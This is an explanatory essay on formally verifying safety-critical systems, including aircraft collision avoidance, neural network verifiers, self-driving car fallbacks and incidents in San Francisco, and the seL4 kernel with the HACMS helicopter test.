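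Unwanted activations were a serious problem because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a system that kept taking the controls from them. The developers therefore ranked their requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the ground. The system waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already. Because it predicts the recovery path instead of enforcing a minimum height, it can leave a jet alone in level flight just above a plain and still intervene much higher up in a steep dive.

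This ranking differs sharply from a rule that puts provable safety first. The Auto GCAS developers accepted that the system would miss some collisions so that pilots would leave it on. That was probably the right choice for a fighter, where the alternative was no protection.

In the latest count, reported in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of the manufacturer's Israeli branch credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft (some F-16s carry two people). These are strong results for such a simple manoeuvre, but the count leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. A dozen rescues also can't show that the system comes close to the one-in-a-billion failure target that aviation sets for its most critical functions.

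Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Taiwan also plans to equip all its F-16Vs with Auto GCAS by the end of 2028. The system will alert the pilot first and change the jet's altitude only if the pilot doesn't respond. Lawmakers had pressed for faster installation after an F-16V disappeared off the east coast in January 2026. But the air force said a computer failure could have caused that crash, and if so, Auto GCAS might not have helped. The system needs working computers, an accurate position and an aircraft that can still carry out the manoeuvre.

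### What the ACAS X proof covered

In the 2024 LessWrong debate, one participant cited a different aviation system, ACAS X, as evidence that formal verification was already mature. ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed the one on today's airliners. It detects nearby aircraft and gives the pilot instructions to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had published *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* in 2015, and the participant noted that the FAA had since deployed ACAS X. The participant thought the main reasons other industries had not adopted such methods were their cost and people not knowing they were possible.

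ACAS X does its searching at design time. Its developers used a probabilistic model of aircraft motion to score each possible piece of advice in a very large number of situations. In flight, the computer looks up the scores and gives the best-scoring advice. This makes the system fast and predictable, but the optimisation balances the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts only on average, so it gives no worst-case bound.

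Jeannin and colleagues worked out where each kind of advice would be safe to give, and used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove these regions correct. They did not try to verify the optimisation itself. Safe here means avoiding a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other. They then compared the regions with the advice from the version of ACAS X under development.

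A simplified case shows what such a region looks like. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same height, closing at 400 m/s. The system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 m/s), and the pilot accelerates upwards at 0.25 g to reach that rate. The aircraft takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, during which the two come 2.2 kilometres closer. They must still be 152 metres apart at the end, so the advice is safe only if the pilot receives it when the aircraft are at least 2.4 kilometres apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the required distance rises to 4.4 kilometres.

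The proof therefore depends on assumptions about the pilot as well as the aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the pilot follows the advice within a known delay and with at least a certain acceleration, and that the other aircraft keeps a straight course at a constant speed. In the example, if the other aircraft starts to climb at the same rate, the vertical gap stops growing and the calculated distance no longer guarantees safe separation.

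Pilots broke this kind of assumption over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The crew of a Russian airliner received an instruction to climb from the older collision-avoidance system and an instruction to descend from an air traffic controller. They followed the controller. The crew of a cargo plane followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

The comparison with the real system found counterexamples, situations where ACAS X's advice conflicted with the safety theorem. Finding these before the system went into service was very useful and is a good argument for the method. However, the 2015 work proved only that a test for safe advice was correct. The system under development did not always pass that test, so the work did not prove ACAS X safe.

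The commenter whose doubts prompted Omohundro to state his rule was responding to the claim that formal verification was mature. The commenter pointed to the simplified model, the reliance on simulations, and the proof's assumption that aircraft respond correctly to commands and have no mechanical faults.

Theorem provers were mature enough in 2015 to handle a model of two moving aircraft, and their results were relevant to a real product, but measurement and simulation were still needed to study how pilots and machines depart from the model. Omohundro's rule, read strictly, would have kept ACAS X out of service, although the older system it replaces also lacks the proof that the rule requires.

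### From a table to a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives advice about turning. Its score table took up more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for the computers on such aircraft. Researchers therefore trained neural networks that approximate the table and take up only a few megabytes.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. Each takes five numbers that describe the positions, directions and speeds of the aircraft, and returns a score for each of five options, which are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

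Each network contains 300 neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The computer performs the same short series of steps for every input, so the time to produce an answer is easy to bound. Proving that the answer is safe is much harder, because training makes the network resemble the table at the points used in training but gives no guarantee about the points in between.

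Engineers wrote ten properties that the networks should have. The software company MathWorks describes the sixth as requiring "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. Because the inputs can vary continuously, no number of test flights or simulated encounters could cover them all.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver for such questions, and proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given range makes a ReLU network violate a given property. It is easy to check a claimed violation by running the network on that input. The difficult part of the proof was showing that a fast method for every network would also solve every SAT problem quickly.

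The aisle problem shows how this works. One of the cart's rules was "not a, or c", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(a − c)

equals 0 if a is 1 and c is 0, which breaks the rule, and equals 1 in the other three cases. One neuron can therefore test this clause, and similar neurons can test the others. The network's inputs may also be fractions, so it needs a way to detect them. For an input between 0 and 1, the expression ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − ½) is zero if a is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. With two such neurons for each variable, one can ask whether any input satisfies all the clauses without triggering a fraction warning. The answer is yes exactly if the original formula has a solution.

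The impossible problem of putting 11 pigeons into 10 holes, one per hole, needs only 781 neurons at one per clause and two per variable. That is less than three times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. As with SAT, this concerns the worst case. Networks trained to avoid collisions don't encode pigeonhole problems and may be much easier to verify.

### How verifiers split the problem

Most current tools start by calculating ranges, as the Linux verifier does. For example, a small network might take one input x between −1 and 1 and output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. But each of the two neurons can produce anything from 0 to 1, so a tool that considers them separately concludes only that the output is at most 2.

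If the property requires an output of at most 1, the tool splits the problem into two cases. The second neuron always gives 0 when x is zero or more, and the first always gives 0 when x is zero or less, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. Together they cover every input, so the property holds. In this method, called branch and bound, the tool calculates a bound for a case, stops if the bound is good enough, and otherwise divides the case into smaller ones.

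If 300 neurons can each be on or off, they could produce 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. In practice, many neurons never switch within the range of inputs being checked, and a good bound settles huge groups of cases together. Better tools calculate tighter bounds, choose more useful splits and process many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it has more neurons that switch on and off but computes exactly the same outputs. The new network is equally safe, but proving this takes longer. Similarly, when Amazon's engineers reordered a formula's clauses, some queries began to time out.

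### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers compare these tools every year in a public competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run each tool on questions with a fixed time limit and award points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results.

Verifying ACAS Xu has become much faster since 2017, when runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. In 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property, and three tools settled them all, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Those 47 are not necessarily all dangerous faults, because the benchmark applies the first four properties to every network, including some that the original specification exempted. For networks of this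 size, a designer can now get a definite answer about such properties in about two minutes.

On the main track, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. A deliberately simple tool settled 46%, so nearly half the questions were fairly easy. These percentages are weak evidence about neural networks in general, because researchers chose the questions to be challenging but not hopeless.

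A larger test by one of the organisers gives a better idea of how often a strong tool runs out of time. It used six image classifiers trained to be robust, meaning that tiny changes to an image should not change the answer. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per pair of image and network to prove that the network was robust on that image or find a counterexample. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 pairs, or 5%.

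| Classifier for small photographs | Correct answers | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network looks less robust in this table, but that may be only because the tool left more questions about it unsettled. If it is robust on every image that caused a timeout, its figure could be as high as 74.61%, while the standard network's could be at most 72.62%. A rule that counts every timeout as a failure would favour the standard network even if the wider one is safer. At design time, engineers can at least respond by running the verifier for longer or training a different network. The competition used 60 of these questions, including 36 chosen because they had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. The best tool settled 38 of the 60.

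### Errors in the verifiers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the competition requires no certificate when a verifier reports that a property holds, so relying on that result means trusting the whole verifier. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. α,β-CROWN did so once and Agate 955 times, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out Agate's counterexamples.

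One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after sampling many inputs and searching around the most extreme outputs. Its developer describes these results as unsound because the search can miss a violation. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, but a tool with a few errors can still do well overall. In an aircraft, a single false proof could cause an accident.

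Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, raises a newer question of trust because its developers built it in two months with the AI system Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it, which is encouraging, but the competition tested it on only a limited set of questions, many of which have no independently known answer. Certificates would remove the need to trust the AI-written code, and the organisers name them as a long-term goal for the competition.

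Many verifiers calculate with exact numbers, but computers round the result of each step, so even a perfect verifier may prove something about a slightly different network from the one that runs. If two pieces of advice have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one scores lowest. The organisers fixed the software version used to test counterexamples so that borderline results would at least be reproducible, but they acknowledge that no such rule can settle these cases for every computer.

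### Verify the network or watch it?

A proof about one piece of advice also does not show that a whole flight is safe. The ten ACAS Xu properties describe what a network should return at a single moment. After the aircraft turns, the system runs the networks again on the new situation. Each answer could satisfy its property and the sequence could still lead to a collision, for example if the advice keeps switching between left and right. A proof for the flight would have to include the motion of both aircraft and the time they take to respond.

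Simplex avoids much of this difficulty because the monitor can check commands without analyzing the network that produced them. In a case study in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, neural networks steer groups of F-16s. The networks occasionally produce unsafe commands, but the monitor checks them before the aircraft carry them out, so the group provably avoids collisions within the model. Engineers don't have to solve an NP-complete problem about the networks, and they can retrain them without repeating a proof.

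For most controllers, that seems the better approach, provided engineers can calculate a recoverable set and the aircraft has room to use it. ACAS Xu is a harder case because it is meant to be the last protection against a collision. If a monitor overrules its advice, another manoeuvre has to be safe, and when two aircraft are closing at 400 m/s, there may soon be no safe manoeuvre left. The monitor could check the advice against safe regions like those Jeannin and colleagues proved, but it would have to start while the other aircraft was still several kilometres away.

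## Self-driving cars and emergency stops that caused harm

A self-driving car should have an easier fallback than an aircraft, because it can stop. Like the warehouse cart, it can store a plan that always ends at a standstill. But it has to stop on a road that other people are using, rather than on a private floor behind a painted line.

Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff may have come closest to proving such a fallback safe in ordinary traffic. They developed their method, online verification, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. The car checks its plans while it drives, one traffic situation at a time.

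### Planning for every lawful movement

The Munich software calculates everything other drivers could lawfully do, whereas an ordinary planner predicts what they will most likely do and chooses a comfortable route that avoids them. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the calculation covers the next three to six seconds. The car may follow a route only if the route is free of foreseeable collisions and the software has also found an emergency manoeuvre.

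To do this quickly, the software replaces real cars and pedestrians with simplified models. Each model can reach every position the real road user could reach, and some it couldn't, so the simplification makes the self-driving car more cautious but never less safe.

Suppose another car is travelling at 8 m/s, can brake or accelerate by at most 5 m/s², and keeps to a speed limit of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). After one second it will be between 5.5 and 10.5 metres further along the road, and after two seconds between 6.4 and 24.3 metres. Possible turns and lane changes widen the region it could occupy. In dense traffic these regions soon cover most of the road, so a checker that required a collision-free route for the next five seconds would reject nearly every route.

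The software therefore verifies only the beginning of the planned route and adds an escape. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the cycle in detail:

1. Any planner, however unreliable, proposes an intended trajectory.
2. The verifier finds the last point on it from which the car can still escape every lawful movement of the others.
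3. From that point it calculates a fail-safe trajectory, which avoids all the regions that others could occupy and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.
4. If this succeeds, the car may drive the new combination. If not, it continues with the last combination that passed, including the escape at the end.

The safety proof is the same induction as for the cart, with a parked car as the base case. In normal driving the car rarely uses the escape, because it has usually verified a new trajectory before it reaches the point where the escape would begin.

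A car can also escape a collision by swerving instead of stopping. Under the limits in Pek and Althoff's tests, a car at 13.9 m/s needs about 28 metres to brake for a stationary obstacle, but only 17 metres to move into a free lane beside it. Software that is allowed to do either can intervene later.

### What the test drives showed

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. For some, they wrote a malicious planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one run, this planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s towards a foam car in its lane. Seven seconds into the run, the fail-safe trajectory took over, and the BMW stopped directly in front of the foam car. In another run, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW avoided a collision in all 127 experiments.

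These runs are good evidence that a real car can carry out the calculated escapes, but weaker evidence about busy streets, because the obstacles were foam dummies or existed only in the car's computer. Pek and Althoff therefore also recorded a human driver in afternoon traffic on a 17-kilometre route near Munich, and later calculated what the software would have done. On average, the prediction took 20.1 milliseconds and the fail-safe planner took 16.1.

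On the drive with the most interventions, the software made 6,157 checks and could not verify 101 of them (1.64%). Pek and Althoff examined all 101 by hand. Their percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Why the check failed | Checks | Was the fallback justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The software was too uncertain about its surroundings | 18 | Yes |
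| A pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road | 3 | Yes |
| The prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The solver failed to find an escape | 14 | No |
| A car ahead drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

More than half the interventions were unnecessary, but the longest of these lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%, which passengers might not have noticed. Omohundro's time limit is meant for cases like the 14 solver failures, in which the car would still have had its previous escape.

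Computing time affects how often the car falls back, because each additional road user makes the check take longer. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff first produce a rough, very cautious verdict, then refine it until computing time runs out. The checker therefore nearly always has some answer at the deadline, and a faster computer lets the car fall back less often.

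Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, tested the method on three difficult scenes recorded in and around Munich: a left turn, a lane change and a pedestrian who crossed while looking at his phone. In the left turn, the software held the car back until a cyclist had definitely passed, then let it turn ahead of the oncoming traffic. Even with a planner that ignored all other road users, the software prevented collisions, though it had to brake at up to 6 m/s² in the left turn.

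In the left turn, the car's escape paths had to end before or after the junction. Pek didn't count stopping inside it as safe, even though a stationary car wouldn't hit anyone.

The scene with the phone shows a weakness in the software's assumption that others obey the law. Pek's rules forbid pedestrians to cross in front of passing cars, so under that assumption the software would have ruled out what the man then did. Pek removed the rule for this pedestrian and suggested that a separate prediction program could decide when to do this. That program would then belong to the trusted base, and nobody has proved that it will recognise every distracted pedestrian.

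Pek told Inverse, an online magazine, that the car is "100 percent safe against legal safety". This claim covers anything a law-abiding driver can do, however surprising, but not someone who deliberately drives into traffic. The Munich group has since extended its predictions to road users that the sensors have not detected, such as a cyclist who may be behind a parked van. This removes the assumption that the sensors detect every road user, but makes the car more cautious near anything that blocks its view.

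### The safe distance to the car ahead

A fail-safe trajectory has to end in a state that remains safe, which on an open road usually means far enough behind the next car. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed a formula for this distance in 2017 as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules designed so that a car that follows them will not cause an accident. Other RSS rules cover cutting in, giving way and poor visibility.

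Let v be the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The car behind needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and during that time it may accelerate by as much as a. It then brakes by at least b, while the car in front brakes by at most B. The required distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the car behind covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

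Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it starts braking, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The required distance between them is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which is roughly two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

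If the cars start at this distance, the car behind cannot hit the car in front, no matter when the front car brakes. But the result depends heavily on the chosen numbers.

| Assumption | Required distance |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m |
| The car behind takes a full second to respond | 56.5 m |
| A wet road reduces its braking to 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| The front car hits a wall and stops dead | 65.4 m |
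| The car behind brakes as hard as the front car | 12.8 m |

If the computer assumes a dry road but the road is wet, the car keeps a gap of 40.4 metres, brakes as designed and still hits the stationary car ahead at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). The proof contains no mistake, but someone chose the wrong value for b.

A cautious value for b also causes problems in city traffic, where human drivers will move into a 40-metre gap and the self-driving car has to drop back each time. Mathematics can't settle the choice between 13 and 40 metres, because it is partly a decision about how much road a society will give up for a stronger guarantee.

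Pek and Althoff use a similar formula without the acceleration during the response time, which gives 35 metres here. They criticise RSS for relying on other people to follow common-sense rules and for lacking a formal specification that a car could check its trajectories against. The first criticism also applies, at least partly, to their own method. They can adjust their predictions when a particular driver misbehaves, but their general guarantee assumes that other people obey the law. They count it as an advantage that after any collision they could show that someone else had broken the rules.

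### Is a car safe if it is never to blame?

In September 2024, shortly after Omohundro stated his rule, David Manheim tried to show in a LessWrong essay, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, that the approach could work for a real product. He builds the argument in layers. The software runs on a proven operating-system kernel. Engineers measure the sensors' failure rates and account for them. A simple, proven program then blocks any command from the driving network that would break the rules of RSS. The neural network remains unproven, as in the Simplex architecture.

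Manheim accepted that such a car could still crash. No car can avoid every reckless driver, so he defined safety as not causing harm. He originally claimed that cars following RSS would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. In the comments on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a critic called this an obvious falsehood. The road may be more slippery than the car estimates, or the software may misread the lane layout even when the sensors work perfectly. An obstruction may also force cars to leave the road for a few metres, where lane rules no longer apply.

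The critic was right about the original claim, and Manheim added a list of exceptions to the essay. His more modest point still holds. The RSS rules turn a vague demand for safe driving into statements that a program can check, and engineers can investigate braking on wet roads much more easily than a whole neural network.

Defining safety by blame causes more trouble when the car has to choose between two harms. Manheim hoped that a self-driving car would swerve away from a speeding oncoming car even if it then hit something stationary. Under a rule that only forbids causing accidents, the car might keep still because the other driver would be to blame. RSS requires the car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, but that doesn't cover a choice between a serious crash and a minor one.

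Omohundro replied that each layer needs a formal model and a proof, and that manufacturers should publish machine-checkable certificates of the whole analysis so the public can trust it. He also wanted to consider people who use the car itself for malicious purposes. Manheim answered that crimes unrelated to how the car drives are outside the scope. For example, a getaway car can always keep a safe distance and stop at red lights.

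Manheim's boundary seems sensible for a company that wants its software licensed to drive, because no motion planner can detect what is in the boot. It fits less well with Omohundro's aim of protecting society from hostile AI. Someone who can direct thousands of driverless cars has a new ability even if each car drives perfectly, so a specification for the fleet would need to define who may give it orders.

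Manheim also discussed attackers who trick a car into pulling over unnecessarily, which he regarded as a nuisance and not a safety issue. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco had already found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Manheim's judgement is probably right for one car on a quiet street, but other events in San Francisco showed how much it depends on where a car stops and how many others stop with it.

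### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing further injuries.

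Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and released their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car. The software then tried to move the car out of traffic and did not keep track of the woman underneath. Cruise had already recalled 950 cars in November 2023. In its notice to the US road safety regulator, it described the defect as pulling over after some crashes when the car should have stayed where it was.

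A minimal risk condition is the state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Engineers often treat the side of the road as the obvious place for it. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape on a fast road, where a car that stays in its lane risks another collision, but it was the worst available choice when a person was under the car.

| Situation | Stopping at once | Moving out of the way |
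|---|---|---|
| A scrape in a fast lane | Cars behind may hit it | Usually safer |
| A person under the car | Usually safer | Drags the person |
| A failed sensor on a level crossing | A train may hit it | Necessary, even with poor sensors |
| A junction without working signals | Blocks traffic and ambulances | Safer if the car can still see well enough |

No single action is safe in every situation in the table. The general proof requires the fallback to be safe from every state the system can reach, and a car can reach all of these situations. A designer therefore has to store several fallbacks and have the car choose between them, which makes the software that recognises the situation part of the trusted base. In a camera-based system, that software is usually a neural network, the kind of component the fallback was supposed to guard against.

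A checker could test the pull-over like any other trajectory and reject it if someone might be in the way. This works only if the checker has information that someone might be there. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects an obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. A person under the car may be outside that field or, as in this case, partly visible but not recognised.

The Munich method suggests a more cautious rule. After any contact with an unknown object, the software could treat the space under and around the car as possibly occupied until a person or a sensor confirms it is clear. This would have stopped the Cruise car from moving, but it would also leave many cars standing in the road after harmless bumps.

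California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. The state's motor vehicle department said the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Quinn Emanuel's report also criticised how Cruise's managers dealt with regulators. If a company's fallback can make an accident worse, outsiders need to see the whole event, including what the car did after its first stop.

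### When hundreds of cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing and did not cross junctions, while others stopped in the middle of junctions and forced drivers to go round them.

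*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

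The city held a hearing on 2 March 2026. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), describes a much more serious disruption than the company's first account did. It reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

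The figure of 1,500 may count some cars more than once. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages, and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars nationwide. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the count covers cars that were out of action for two minutes or more. Even if far fewer separate cars were involved, the delays to emergency services are well documented.

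The people who could have moved the cars were hard to reach. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that it employed 70 remote operators for its entire fleet. Its representatives declined to say how long stalled cars had blocked the streets.

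Asking a human for help is a reasonable fallback when a single car can't handle a situation. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each needs a remote operator 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 10 cars need help at once, and the chance that more than 30 do at any given moment is below one in ten million. With 30 operators, the company would seem very well prepared.

But this calculation fails if a single event causes all the cars to need help. Suppose the operators can answer 60 requests a minute and a blackout produces 100 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait nearly seven minutes more. The stopped cars also block other cars, which may then need help.

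Waymo says that it introduced its confirmation requests at an early, cautious stage of its service and that they had worked well in smaller outages. This is plausible, and it shows why experience with a small fleet is poor evidence about a large one. The cars shared the same software, traffic lights and pool of operators, so the fleet could fail in a way that a single car could not.

A proof about one car doesn't cover the fleet, because each car could satisfy "never hit anything" while the fleet violated "never block an ambulance". Designers would need a specification for the fleet, such as a limit on how many cars may stand in traffic on the same route. They would also need to prove that the shared resources behind the fallback, including parking space and human attention, are sufficient even if every car needs them at once. If they can't prove that, the fallback should not depend on those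 resources. Pek's requirement that an escape never end inside a junction would partly help, but a long queue before the junction can still hold up a fire engine.

Waymo has reduced its cars' dependence on operators. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that the company can now send instructions directly to its cars during a large outage, so that they cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue. It also creates a new shared component through which one wrong or forged instruction could affect the whole fleet. The channel needs authentication and limits on the instructions it can carry.

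City officials also wanted Waymo's software to receive the fire department's notices to avoid an area, a simpler measure meant to keep cars from driving into emergency scenes. Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the hearing. The day before, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Only one car was involved, which suggests that adding operators for large outages will not be enough.

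Omohundro's rule, read strictly, would keep all these cars off public roads, because nobody has proved a bound on the harm they can do. KQED quotes Waymo's claim that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. The company's figure leaves out harm from delayed ambulances, but if it is even roughly right, waiting for a complete proof would also have led to injuries. Requiring companies to prove only what their cars do when they fall back would have addressed both the Cruise and the Waymo failures, with much less harm from delay.

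California has so far chosen to regulate how quickly driverless car companies answer calls from emergency workers. From July 2026, a state law requires the companies to let these workers reach a human within 30 seconds. That limit is clear and far better than 53 minutes, but San Francisco's fire department told the hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car even after they answer, so firefighters have to move it themselves.

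## Proven software, from a helicopter's kernel to code written by AI

A proof about a car or an aircraft has to describe the weather, the road surface and other people. Software should suit Omohundro's rule better, because engineers have a program's complete text and can work out what each line does. In the best-known attempt, researchers in Australia proved an operating-system kernel called seL4 correct in 2009.

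seL4 is a microkernel. It contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs, while device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. This kept it to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, whereas Linux has tens of millions of lines. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that names the object and the permitted uses.

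### What the researchers proved

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel should do. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code that runs. The team used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to show that each lower level refines the one above it, meaning that it does only what the level above allows.

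Suppose the abstract specification keeps the waiting programs in a plain list, while the C code keeps them in a chain of records that point to one another. A relation R specifies which chains represent which lists. The team had to prove that if R holds before a request, then R relates every state the C code can reach by the end of it to a state the specification allows. By induction, the code and the specification still match after any number of requests. The proof places no limits on what other programs do, so it covers malicious ones too. It also implies that, if its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop.

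The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took up 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. One invariant is that every record's backward pointer in the chain must lead to the record before it. Adding a record briefly breaks this rule, and any other function could damage the chain by writing to the wrong place, so the team had to show that the whole kernel preserves the rule.

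Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144. Many of these were simple typing mistakes, but they could often have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. For some versions of the kernel, the project's researchers have proved that the machine code matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. They have also proved that one program cannot change another's data, block its access to resources or read its secrets without permission.

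### Errors below the proof

Over the same period, the project found small defects in every kind of code and assumption that the proof does not cover, including hardware, the compiler and the boot code. The same people wrote both parts of the kernel, so this contrast is good evidence that the proof accounts for the difference. Attackers are therefore likely to look for flaws in what the proof leaves out. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the boot code, handwritten assembly and cache handling among the parts that people review by hand.

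The proof about secrets leaves out timing. Suppose two programs share a cache, the processor's small fast memory. The first program fills the cache if a secret bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. The second program times its own reads, which are slower when the cache is full of the first program's data. With 1,000 reliable measurements per second, the second program could learn a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second, even though the kernel never let it read the key.

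The Rowhammer attack goes further because it changes data. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row of cells, usually every 64 milliseconds. Each time a program opens a row, it slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it, and enough openings between refreshes can flip bits there. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel caused errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, after as few as 139,000 openings. The following year, Google engineers took control of Linux by flipping bits in a page table, which records what memory a program may use.

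seL4 keeps its page tables in the same kind of memory. A flipped bit could give a program access that the kernel never granted, even though every line of the kernel had run correctly. The theorem would still be true, because it assumes that memory keeps what the kernel writes to it.

Engineers could move this assumption down a level by proving that the memory controller never opens a row more than N times between refreshes. Only N would then depend on measurements of the chip. But manufacturers keep packing cells closer together, and by 2020 some chips failed after fewer than 10,000 openings. A proof that used the 2014 value of N would not protect those chips.

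### The attack on a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested proven software under attack in its HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme, which began in 2012 under the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher. One test vehicle was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its mission computer communicates with the ground, runs the camera and passes commands to a separate flight computer.

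Engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4. They left the camera software on Linux but confined it to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own share of memory. They put the software that communicates with the ground and the flight computer into separate compartments. seL4 allowed only the connections between compartments that the design listed.

The professional attackers had six weeks and started with control of the camera's Linux system, as if they had already broken in. They could do what they liked with the camera software but could not get out of its compartment or disturb the rest of the helicopter. One team's failure does not prove that a better attacker would also fail. But this team started with a large advantage, and an attacker with the same access to an ordinary Linux computer would have had a much better chance of reaching everything on it.

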